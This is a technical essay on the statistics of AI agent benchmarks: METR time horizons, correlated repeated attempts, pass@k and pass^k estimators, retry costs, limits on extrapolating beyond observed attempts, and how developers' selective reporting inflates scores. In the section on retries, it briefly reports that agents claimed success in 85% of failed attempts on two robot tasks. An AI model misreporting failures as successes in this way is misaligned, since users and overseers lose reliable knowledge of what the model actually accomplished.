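METR's time horizon replaces fitted difficulties with the time a task takes a skilled person. Contractors attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks in the current data, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it relies on an expert's value instead. If t is the human time, METR fits

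ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

separately for each agent. The number h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the curve predicts an even chance of success. This is the two-parameter model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope β belongs to the agent instead of the task. The horizon says nothing about how long the agent itself works.

Human time gives the scale a unit that people understand, and lets evaluators place an agent on the scale without running any others. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a slope β of 0.6.

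METR calculates its intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks within the groups, then attempts, and these intervals have become very wide. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

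If an agent succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% (its time horizon) can't be estimated from the data. AISI's separate set of hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without the limit are too high for it to calculate time horizons.

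METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the results of Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Giving all agents' curves the same slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative METR tried. Other reasonable choices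 of curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single agent's horizon.

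The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI agent. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, giving each task its own difficulty and using human time only to predict it. Human time predicts difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The link is weaker across the more varied benchmarks of Krsteski and Meyer. For the 1,676 tasks with human times, a line predicting log time from fitted difficulty reached a rank correlation of 0.42. In a suite of ten tasks, human times can distinguish tasks that take minutes from tasks that take a day, but they are a poor guide to finer differences in difficulty.

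### Is one ability enough?

In all these models, an agent has a single ability that applies to every kind of task. The CWE-bench results contradict this. Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved in four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did.

Even if the agents were identical, luck would produce some tasks that one agent solved and the other never did. Opus succeeded in all four attempts at 132 tasks, in one to three attempts at 66, and in none at 52. A beta distribution of success probabilities fits those counts closely. If both agents had the same probability at every task, drawn from that distribution, we would expect about 21 tasks that only one agent solved. The actual number was 50. The small difference in the agents' overall success rates explains only a little of the excess, so different tasks are hard for the two agents.

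Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues instead point out that different agents lead on different types of security flaw. This is weaker evidence, because each type has only 17 to 40 tasks and the top four agents' scores are so close that chance alone would change their order from one type to another.

METR's data contain a clearer case of a specific strength. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks from its suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Those tasks were easier for Opus 4.6 than their human times would suggest, whether or not it had trained on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation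 problem in general.

Analysts can add more abilities to the model, such as one for optimisation and another for debugging, but ten tasks are too few to estimate them. It is more practical to use a single ability and apply it only to tasks like those in the suite.

### Do difficulties carry over to new agents and harnesses?

Borrowed difficulties come from older agents, often in other harnesses. Ge and colleagues tested whether this matters by treating an agent's ability as the sum of one part for the model and one for the harness. For model-harness combinations they had held out, the AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.949 and 0.935 for a statistical model fitted to all the results. So a harness seems to help by about the same amount on most tasks, whichever model it runs.

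These estimates can replace some testing. For a new combination of a known model and a known harness, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 logits on average before the agent had attempted any tasks. An estimate that started from a weak prior needed about ten randomly chosen tasks to become as accurate. After about 40 tasks, starting from the prediction no longer made the estimate more accurate.

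The result doesn't extend to a model or harness missing from the earlier data, and a newly announced agent usually includes one or the other. Ge and colleagues also expect the simple sum to work less well as companies train models for their own harnesses.

A fitted difficulty can also reflect factors unrelated to skill. Krsteski and Meyer discuss a SWE-bench task that was much harder for agents than predicted because its description was missing information, and another that was easier than predicted and showed signs that its solution had leaked into training data. A leak makes a task easier only for agents whose training data included the solution, so the fitted difficulty won't carry over to other agents.

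### Why repeated attempts look more informative than they are

The binomial version of the Rasch model assumes that attempts are independent once ability and difficulty are known, so it counts ten attempts at each of ten tasks as 100 separate pieces of evidence. For the developer's table, with 90 successes in 100 attempts at tasks of difficulty −2, the standard error of the ability estimate falls from 1.05 logits to 0.33. The predicted success rate on a task of difficulty 2 is still 14%, but its interval narrows from 2–57% to 8–24%.

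That precision is false. In the table, the agent failed one task ten times in a row. If its true probability of success on that task were 90%, as the model implies, this would happen once in ten billion sets of ten attempts. Something about the task doesn't suit this agent, or the task is harder than the analyst thought, and either problem would affect all ten attempts in the same way.

One solution is to let the agent's probability of success at each task vary around the value that the model predicts. Both Nguyen and Fithian and one of METR's alternative fits draw it from a beta distribution. This introduces a correlation, ρ, between attempts by the same agent at the same task that remains after accounting for ability and difficulty. It plays the same part as the intraclass correlation in the effective sample size, so with M tasks of equal difficulty and N attempts at each, the standard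 error of the ability is approximately

√[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / (MNp(1 − p))]

For ten attempts at each of ten tasks, with a 90% success rate, this gives:

| Remaining correlation ρ | Standard error of ability, in logits | Independent attempts per task that would be as informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

METR set ρ at 0.1 in its alternative fit, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimate it from the data. Good difficulty estimates make ρ smaller than the intraclass correlation because they explain part of the variation between tasks. The time humans take to complete a task leaves much of that variation unexplained when used alone. METR found that the GPT-5 agent either always succeeded or always failed on two-thirds of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours. If the agent had had an even chance at every one of these tasks,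 six independent attempts would have produced such uniform results on about 3% of them.

An analyst can run the same check on any table with repeated attempts by simulating results from the fitted model and comparing the simulated and observed numbers of tasks with all successes or all failures. In the developer's table, every task had either all successes or all failures, so ρ is close to 1. The standard error is then about one logit, the same as after the first ten attempts.

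## Comparing results obtained with different numbers of attempts

Suppose a rival company announces that its agent solved all ten of the developer's tasks, with up to five attempts at each. The developer's agent solved nine of them with one attempt each. Readers can't tell from these results which agent is better, because extra attempts can raise but never lower the number of tasks an agent solves at least once. If both companies publish the result of every attempt, readers can estimate how the agents compare with equal numbers of attempts.

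### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

An agent makes five attempts at a task and succeeds twice. We can estimate its pass@3, the probability of at least one success in three attempts, by counting the ways to choose three of the five attempts. There are ten, and only one consists entirely of failures, so the estimate is 0.90. This method is better than the more obvious one of using the 40% success rate to calculate 1 − 0.6³, which gives 0.78.

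The same reasoning works for pass^2, the probability of succeeding twice in a row. Only one of the ten possible pairs of attempts contains both successes, so the estimate is 0.10. Squaring the observed success rate would instead give 0.4², or 0.16.

For c successes in n attempts, with C(a, b) standing for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the general formulas are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

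pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

These estimates work only if k is no larger than n. Milletarì and Kundu explain both as averages over every subset of k attempts. They are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test they average out to the true values. The obvious method is biased because it in effect draws attempts with replacement, so it can count the same success twice. If the agent's true success rate at this task is 40%, the true pass@3 is 78% and the true pass^2 is 16%. Over many five-attempt tests, the obvious method would average 70% and 21%.

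In a single test, 0.90 isn't necessarily closer to the truth than 0.78. The unbiased formulas are most useful for averages over many tasks, where random errors partly cancel out but a bias in the same direction on every task does not.

The variance of the estimates depends on how much the subsets overlap. For a task with success probability p, the variance of the pass^k estimate is

Σ w(r) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), summed over r = 1 to k

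where w(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the probability that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r attempts. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k. With five attempts and a true rate of 40%, the standard deviation is 28 percentage points for pass@3 and 19 for pass^2, so the estimates for a single task are very rough. In practice the analyst has to use c/n in place of p. As with the Wald interval, this gives a standard error of zero if the agent always succeeded or always failed.

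For a fixed suite of M tasks, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the per-task variances, divided by M. For the task population, it is the standard deviation of the per-task estimates divided by √M, as it is for the single-attempt rate.

Analysts have to estimate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average the results. Applying the formulas to a suite's average success rate overstates pass@k and understates pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty. In the developer's full table, pass@3 and pass^3 are both 90%, but calculating them from the overall 90% success rate would give 99.9% and 73%.

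### How much the number of attempts matters

A model's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it must solve a task at least once or on every attempt. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or granting an employee access to a program. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% all 20 times. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved practically all of them at least once and about two in a million all 20 times.

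Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt rate, 66.5%, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. Comparing its single-attempt rate with Qwen's 89.4%, which is not a single-attempt rate, would make Qwen look much better.

The same reversal occurs with only three attempts. On the 29 game-programming tasks in *CUA-SWE*, Claude Fable 5 solved 41% in three attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 38% in one. Astra leads by 21 points when both models get one attempt and when both get three.

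Astra's results on these tasks show why it is better to average over subsets of attempts than to count attempts in order. Counted in order, Astra had solved 11 tasks after one attempt, 17 after two and 18 after three, a gain of 24 percentage points. This overstates the benefit of retrying because the first round was Astra's worst, while the other two averaged 16.5 successes each. Averaged over all subsets, the success rates for one, two and three attempts are 51%, 60% and 62%, a gain of about 12 points.

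The first round of game tasks was also the worst for the other two models that made three attempts. Sol solved 3 tasks in the first round and an average of 7.5 in the later ones, while Fable solved 5 and then an average of 9.5. If the order of attempts made no difference, first rounds this poor would occur about once in 30,000 studies. Something probably changed between rounds, even though every attempt started from a fresh workspace under the same stated settings. Averaging over subsets can't correct for such a change, because it assumes the attempts are interchangeable. On web tasks, the three models showed no consistent difference between rounds.

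Even at equal k, a comparison between agents depends partly on which tasks happened to be chosen. Astra led Sol by 17 points at three attempts on the 36 web tasks. Resampling tasks gave an interval of 3 to 31 points for this lead, while resampling whole families of related tasks gave an interval of −7 to 43.

Whether a comparison shows a difference can depend on k. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on tasks of the kind Li and colleagues used. The training raised its single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 points in each of the five business areas. At five attempts the overall difference was no longer significant, and at 20 it had almost disappeared. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do, without enabling it to do many new ones. That is valuable to a customer who gets one attempt, but it would barely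 show in a comparison at pass@20.

### Retries that are not fresh attempts

Pass@k describes fresh attempts, in which the agent has no memory of earlier attempts and the environment is reset to its starting state. Many published results allow retries that don't meet these conditions, so they can't be compared with pass@k even when the number of attempts is the same.

Later attempts often differ from the first because the agent remembers its failures. In *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models controlled a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, with three versions of each. Every task had a hidden trap, such as a lock that opens in the unexpected direction. After a failure, the agent learned that it had failed and kept a full record of its actions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the first attempt in 50.0% of cases and within three attempts in 86.7%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 47.5%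 and 82.5%.

To separate learning from repetition, Xie and colleagues also had fresh agents with no memory of earlier attempts do the retries, on the 34 tasks where the scene returned to its starting state. Astra's success rate on these tasks was 45% after one attempt. After three attempts, it was 62% without memory and 86% with it, so repetition accounted for about 17 points of the gain and memory for about 24. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, three attempts without memory would have reached 83%. The actual rate was lower because an agent that falls for a trap once will often fall for it again.

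Success rates on retries also depend on how much feedback the agent gets. When Xie and colleagues told fresh agents the hidden cause of an earlier failure, Opus 5.5's recovery rate rose from 43% to 93%. A retry with a detailed error report is therefore much easier than one where the agent learns only that it failed.

The environment may also have changed between attempts. In six of the 40 robot tasks, a retry starts from the state the previous attempt left, which is realistic for many jobs. Li and colleagues restore the databases before every attempt, as measuring pass@k requires. But a company whose agent has refunded the wrong customer can't simply try again, because the first attempt has already done harm and the second would be a different task.

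Finally, pass@k doesn't account for mistakes in choosing which result to use. Suppose a checker accepts every good result and one in ten bad ones, and the agent retries until the checker accepts something. On a task where each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the accepted result will be good only 53% of the time, however many attempts the agent makes. On a task with a 90% chance, it will be good 99% of the time. A weak checker is therefore most harmful on hard tasks, where retries would otherwise help most.

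Agents can be bad at judging whether they succeeded. On two robot tasks where failure is hard to see, they claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In the office tasks, many failed attempts ended without any error after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so the absence of an error did not prove success either.

### Using the largest number of attempts that all agents share

If the retries are fresh and the testers chose the number of attempts in advance, the simplest fair comparison is of pass@k at the largest k that every agent's data support. With 20 attempts per task for one agent and three for another, a reader can compare pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3. Averaging over all subsets of k attempts from the 20 is better than discarding 17 of them. If the number of attempts varies between tasks, k can be no larger than the smallest number of attempts on any task.

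Readers can calculate a success rate only for the same number of attempts or fewer, and they need the results for each attempt. The rival company reported only that its agent solved every task within five attempts, so readers cannot calculate its single-attempt rate. But they can calculate a pass@5 of 90% from the developer's table, which has ten attempts per task, and compare it with the rival's 100%. The difference is a single task, so there is no good evidence that either agent is better. The subset formulas do not apply if a tester stopped retrying a task as soon as the agent succeeded.

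### Equal attempts are not equal budgets

The number of tokens used in an attempt varies with the model and the harness. In the robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used an average of 23.3 million tokens per task version, compared with 4.3 million for GPT-6 Astra. Both could make up to three attempts. DeepSeek made more attempts because it failed more often, but the published success rates imply that it also used at least three times as many tokens per attempt. DeepSeek's token use ranged from 19.4 million to 32.5 million across three harnesses, although its three-attempt success rate was 24% or 25% in each.

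An agent can also retry within an attempt. In 87% of its first-attempt successes on the robot tasks, Astra made a mistake and repaired it before finishing. Similarly, a coding agent might run its own tests and rewrite its code five times, and a harness could run three copies of a model and submit the best result as one attempt. A single attempt with a large budget may therefore involve more trial and error than three attempts with small budgets.

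The alternative is to compare agents at the same number of tokens, the same time or the same cost. Each has drawbacks:

- Tokens are easy to count, but their price differs between models. Many are also cheap repeats of earlier input, which Xie and colleagues include in their totals.
- Time matters to users, but it depends on the hardware and on how busy the servers are.
- Money is usually what a buyer cares about. Prices change, however, and the total should include checking the results and any computing the agent's experiments require.

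Comparing agents at a single budget is enough if their success rates have levelled off by that point. Otherwise it is better to plot success rate against budget, because the curves may cross, with one agent better at a small budget and another at a large one. In AISI's simulated network attacks, newer models progress faster at small budgets and keep progressing at budgets where older ones level off. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the gains between generations mainly to newer models completing more tasks, more reliably, and less to their using fewer tokens for the same work. If so, a test with a small budget will understate how much better the newer models are.

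In July 2026, METR introduced a way to summarise such curves. Its "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same budget. This suits work where agents do better on small budgets but people improve more with additional spending. The measure has no finite value if the agent is better at every budget, and it is unstable if the two curves are nearly parallel.

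The curves are hard to measure. The method that takes the least compute is to run an agent once with a large budget and record its progress along the way. But an agent given a week may plan differently from one given a day, so its progress after one day can be less than it would achieve with a one-day budget. Separate runs at each budget avoid this problem but take more compute.

### What an additional success costs

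Each retry is worse value than the one before, even if every attempt costs the same. Huang (2026) calculated this in *The Retry Tax* for a simple policy. After a failure, the policy restores the original files and instructions and runs the agent again, stopping at the first success or at a fixed maximum number of attempts. Huang used four recorded runs of the coding agent OpenHands, with GPT-5, on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, and averaged the results over every possible order of the runs.

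| Maximum attempts | Tasks completed | Spending per task | Cost per completed task | Cost per additional completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

Allowing four attempts costs only 2.2 times as much as allowing one, because most tasks need only one. But after each attempt, a larger share of the remaining tasks are hard. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success at half its tasks and a 10% chance at the rest. After one attempt it has completed half the tasks, and nine in ten of the remaining ones are hard. A second attempt at the remaining tasks raises completion to only 59% but increases total spending by half. If an attempt costs $1, the cost per completed task rises from $2.00 to $2.54. If the agent instead had a 50% chance at every task,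 two attempts would complete 75% of them and the cost per completed task would stay at $2.00.

Huang proves that if all attempts cost the same, are independent and have a fixed chance of success at each task, this policy never lowers the cost per completed task. With a maximum of two attempts, the cost is higher than with one by a factor of

1 + B / pass@2

where B is the variance of success probabilities between tasks. So the variance that makes a small suite an unreliable guide to new tasks also makes retries expensive.

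The increase in cost per completed task varies a lot in practice. For OpenHands, the cost was about 90% higher with four attempts than with one. The typical increase was 77% across the 12 combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, and 24% for four agents on a customer-service test.

Retrying can still be worthwhile. Ten dollars for one more repaired bug may be far cheaper than an hour of a programmer's time, and Huang recommends allowing another attempt whenever the extra successes are worth more than they cost. But that decision shouldn't be based on the average of $1.32, because the last successes cost $10.14 each. The calculation also relies on the benchmark's own tests to decide when to stop, and leaves out their cost. A company without such tests would have to pay for checking, and would sometimes stop at a bad result.

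### Predicting the result of more attempts than anyone made

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task do not in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even with infinitely many tasks. If an agent is run 16 times on each task, for example, a curve fitted to the results may be wrong about how many tasks the agent would solve in 1,000 attempts.

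The proof depends on what the table can show about p, the success probability, which varies from task to task. With n attempts per task, the distribution of success counts determines only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. Pass@k depends on the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, whose expansion includes pᵏ. If k is larger than n, different populations of tasks can have the same averages up to pⁿ but different values of pass@k.

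The following example is a small version of one of their constructions. In one population of tasks, the agent's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In another, half the tasks have a success probability of 21.1% and half have 78.9%. With three attempts per task, both populations produce the same results on average: a quarter of the tasks have no successes, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. But pass@10 is 91% in the first population and 95% in the second. After 100 attempts per task, the expected share of tasks still unsolved is about 1% in the first population and about one in 40 billion in the second.

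The difference comes from very hard tasks. If an agent has a one-in-500 chance of succeeding at a task, 16 attempts will almost always all fail, just as they would if the task were impossible, but 1,000 attempts will usually include a success. Testing more tasks doesn't help, because 16 attempts per task are still too few to distinguish very hard tasks from impossible ones.

An exception would arise if, across infinitely many tasks with two or more attempts each, every task's attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Every success probability would then be 0 or 1, and pass@k would be the same for every k. The developer's table shows this pattern, but ten tasks are too few to establish that every probability is 0 or 1. The theorem also treats tasks as draws from a population. For a fixed list, an evaluator can estimate each task's success probability from its own attempts, though 16 attempts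 still give little information about probabilities close to zero.

Singh and Singh examined how much this matters using data that Brown and colleagues released in 2024. In these data, two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. Singh and Singh treated the observed success frequencies as the true probabilities and calculated the results that 16 attempts at each of infinitely many such tasks would give. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates after 1,000 attempts that were compatible with those results.

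| Problems and model | Actual failure rate after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 |
| MATH, 70B model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 |
| GSM8K, 70B model | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 |
| CodeContests, 70B model | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 |

The factor of 2,612 sounds large because it compares failure rates. In terms of pass@1000, the range is only from about 92% to nearly 100%. CodeContests has the smallest factor but the most uncertain success rate, from 22.5% to 49.7%. Whether to compare failure rates or success rates depends on the use. The difference between eventually solving 97% and 99.9% of tasks may not matter to a customer, but it may matter a great deal to a defender facing an attacker who can retry thousands of times.

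The ranges narrow quickly with more attempts per task. With 64 attempts, the ranges for the two MATH rows shrank to about 3% of their value, and the other two shrank almost to a point. These results assume infinitely many tasks, so a real suite would also have the usual sampling error.

For real suites, Singh and Singh offer a simple, conservative bound. Let F(n) be the probability that an agent fails all n attempts at a randomly drawn task. Then

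F(n)^(k/n) ≤ F(k) ≤ F(n)

The upper limit applies if every task the agent has failed so far is impossible for it, so further attempts achieve nothing. The lower limit applies if all tasks are equally hard, so further attempts help as much as possible. Since F(n) is unknown, the analyst replaces it with the ends of its Clopper–Pearson interval. In the developer's table, the agent failed all ten attempts at one of the ten tasks, which gives an interval for F(10) of 0.3% to 44.5%. The bounds then put pass@100 between 55.5% and almost 100%. Even 16 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems would typically give a range of 58% to 100% for the smaller model's pass@1000, whose actual value is 93%.

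People who make such forecasts can reasonably reply that every prediction beyond the data needs an assumption, and that theirs can be tested. One approach fits a power law, in which failures fall by a constant factor each time the number of attempts doubles. Another fits a beta-binomial model to the success counts, which assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution. Brown and colleagues found that curves of the power-law type often described measured results over four orders of magnitude. By contrast, the distributions at the ends of Singh and Singh's ranges are artificial. With 16 attempts, they put all the tasks at just nine success probabilities, one of which is exactly 0 or 1. A forecaster can fairly say that few real suites have such distributions.

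Singh and Singh accept that parametric forecasts can be useful, and their comparison partly supports their use. They fitted a beta-binomial model to the results of 64 attempts and compared its forecasts for 1,000 attempts with lightly smoothed frequencies from the full data. All four pass@1000 forecasts were within about four percentage points of the full-data values.

But on GSM8K the beta model predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, while the estimate from the full data was 0.21%. The language model solved one of the 127 problems only 13 times in 10,000 attempts, but succeeded more than 20% of the time on each of the others. A smooth beta curve fitted to the easy problems assigns almost no probability to a single very hard one. The same kind of error could plausibly occur in agent suites, which commonly have one broken or unusually difficult task among many easy ones.

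The best evidence for a forecast is that the same method has correctly predicted held-out results at a larger number of attempts. This test is affordable for short mathematics problems. But 1,000 attempts at each of PaperBench's twenty papers would cost about $9.5 million, so forecasts for long agent tasks may never be tested this way.

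## Scores whose number of attempts is unreported or depended on the results

The developer that announced a score of 9 out of 10 did not mention retries. If it counted a task as solved whenever one of k attempts succeeded, its 90% is an estimate of pass@k, but a customer who will run the agent once per job needs pass@1. Readers can work out how far apart pass@k and pass@1 can be even without the result of every attempt.

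### How low could the single-attempt rate be?

Let q be the agent's probability of failing one attempt at a task. It fails all k attempts with probability qᵏ, so if pass@k is s, the average of qᵏ over the tasks is 1 − s. Two facts limit the average of q:

- Since q is a probability, qᵏ is never larger than q. The average of q is therefore at least 1 − s, and the single-attempt success rate is at most s.
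- The average of qᵏ is never smaller than the kth power of the average of q (Jensen's inequality). The average of q is therefore at most (1 − s)^(1/k).

Together these give

1 − (1 − s)^(1/k) ≤ pass@1 ≤ s

This is Singh and Singh's bound on further attempts, applied in the opposite direction.

If s is 90%, the lower end is 90% for one attempt, 54% for three and 21% for ten. An agent is at the lower end if every task is equally hard for it. For example, an agent with a 21% chance of solving each task on any one attempt will solve about 90% of the tasks within ten attempts. An agent is at the upper end if it solves the same 90% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest.

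The bounds still hold if the tester stopped at the first success, because further attempts couldn't have changed whether the task counted as solved. If some tasks had more attempts than others, using the largest number of attempts gives a safe lower bound.

The score s is also uncertain because it comes from only ten tasks. The exact interval for 9 of 10 now applies to pass@k, and its lower limit is 55.5%. Putting that limit into the formula with ten attempts per task reduces the lower end of the range for the single-attempt success rate to about 8%.

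| Attempts allowed per task | Single-attempt rate if pass@k is exactly 90% | Estimate if the intraclass correlation is 0.6 | Range including sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 2 | 68% to 90% | 85% | 33% to 99.7% |
| 3 | 54% to 90% | 81% | 24% to 99.7% |
| 5 | 37% to 90% | 77% | 15% to 99.7% |
| 10 | 21% to 90% | 70% | 8% to 99.7% |
| 100 | 2% to 90% | 52% | 0.8% to 99.7% |

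A reader of an incomplete announcement can use the row for the largest number of attempts that seems plausible. A hundred attempts are unlikely if each one takes a day and costs hundreds of dollars, but not if each takes five minutes. The third column assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution with the intraclass correlation suggested earlier as a working figure. Its values are reasonable best guesses, but they depend mostly on that assumption.

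For a perfect score, the formula gives a lower end of 100% for any k, so the exact lower limit is needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks and gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds completely. The exact lower limit for 41 of 41 is 91%, so if the tasks were a random sample, the single-attempt rate for complete success could be as low as 39%.

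Developers sometimes publish both rates, so readers can check the bounds. On SRE-Bench, a set of 262 software-analysis tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Those figures imply a single-attempt rate between 70% and 99% for Astra and between 25% and 69% for Sol. The published single-attempt rates are 88.0% and 55.9%, both in the upper half of their ranges, as expected when tasks differ a lot in difficulty.

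### The best of several runs

OpenAI's four-attempt score on SRE-Bench is not the best of four runs of the whole suite, although the system card's description of it, "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", could also mean that. An 88% score on 262 tasks would vary by chance with a standard deviation of at most two points, and the gap is 11 points.

Developers sometimes publish only the best of several runs, which affects the score differently from retries. An agent with a true success rate of 60% on every task scores at least 9 of 10 in 4.6% of runs. If the developer runs the suite ten times and publishes the best result, the chance that it is at least 9 of 10 is 1 − (1 − 0.046)¹⁰, or about 38%. Allowing for this selection lowers the exact lower confidence limit for 9 of 10 from 55.5% to 42%.

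Retrying tasks inflates the score much more than reporting the best of ten runs. With three attempts per task, the same agent would solve at least nine tasks 87% of the time. Retries let the developer combine successes from different runs, whereas the best of ten runs must have nine successes in a single run.

The 38% is also a worst case for an agent that averages 60% on the suite. If the agent always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four, every run scores 6, so picking the best run doesn't raise the score.

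Developers also choose between versions of an agent. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reported "best-harness success rates" for one of its suites in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Choosing the best harness is sensible because a user would do the same, but the highest score tends to overstate that harness's true success rate. If five harnesses each had a true success rate of 10% on the suite's 197 challenges, the highest of their five scores would average up to 12.5%. A tester can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of attempts and reporting its score on a new set.

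Another remedy is to publish all the results. OpenAI scored two versions of Astra at 0.40 and 0.35 on a protein-prediction test. It put the higher score in its table but reported both in the text, so readers can take the selection into account.

### Results that decide how many attempts there are

Stopping at the first success saves money, but the resulting table is easy to misread. Take again the agent with a 90% chance at half its tasks and a 10% chance at the rest, whose single-attempt rate is 50%. The tester allows up to three attempts and stops when one succeeds. On average, four ways of summarising the results would give:

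- 64%, from counting the tasks solved.
- 56%, from working out the success rate on each task and averaging over tasks.
- 33%, from dividing all successes by all attempts. This is too low because the hard tasks use up most of the attempts.
- 50%, from counting only the first attempt at each task.

The first attempts alone are enough for an unbiased estimate. A hierarchical model can also use the later attempts if the tester recorded how many there were.

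Extending only the runs that look promising is more harmful, because the abandoned runs usually go unreported. Suppose a developer abandons any ten-task run in which the agent fails at least two of the first five tasks, then starts again and reports the first run that reaches the end. An agent with a true success rate of 60% will score at least 9 of 10 in 14% of the completed runs, compared with 5% if every run were completed, and its average reported score will be 72%.

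Testers can legitimately drop an attempt because of a technical fault, such as a server going down before the agent has done anything. But they mostly look for faults after a failure, and few check their successes for a broken environment that made the task too easy. It is better to decide on each exclusion without knowing the score. A crash that the agent caused, for example by filling the disk, should count as a failure.

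If the developer states how many attempts it dropped, readers can work out the lowest and highest possible scores. For example, if 9 of 10 reported attempts succeeded and three others were dropped, the full result lies between 9 of 13 (69%) and 12 of 13 (92%).

Refusals can also change a score substantially. On a set of 156 questions about laboratory protocols, OpenAI reports a score of 48.44% for Astra and a "refusal-adjusted" score of 63.46%. If the adjustment simply leaves out refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of them. The unadjusted score describes what a user would get from the model as tested, but the adjusted score is a better estimate of the model's ability to answer the questions, assuming the refused ones were no harder than the rest.

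### Does the stopping rule matter if every attempt is reported?

Suppose the developer publishes every attempt, one per task, and there are nine successes followed by a failure. The developer may have planned to run ten tasks or to continue until the first failure. Statisticians disagree about whether it matters which plan it followed.

In a Bayesian analysis, the reason for stopping doesn't affect the posterior. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) calls this the Stopping Rule Principle. If the true success rate is θ, this exact sequence of nine successes and one failure has probability θ⁹(1 − θ) under either plan. With a uniform prior, the credible interval is 59% to 98% in both cases.

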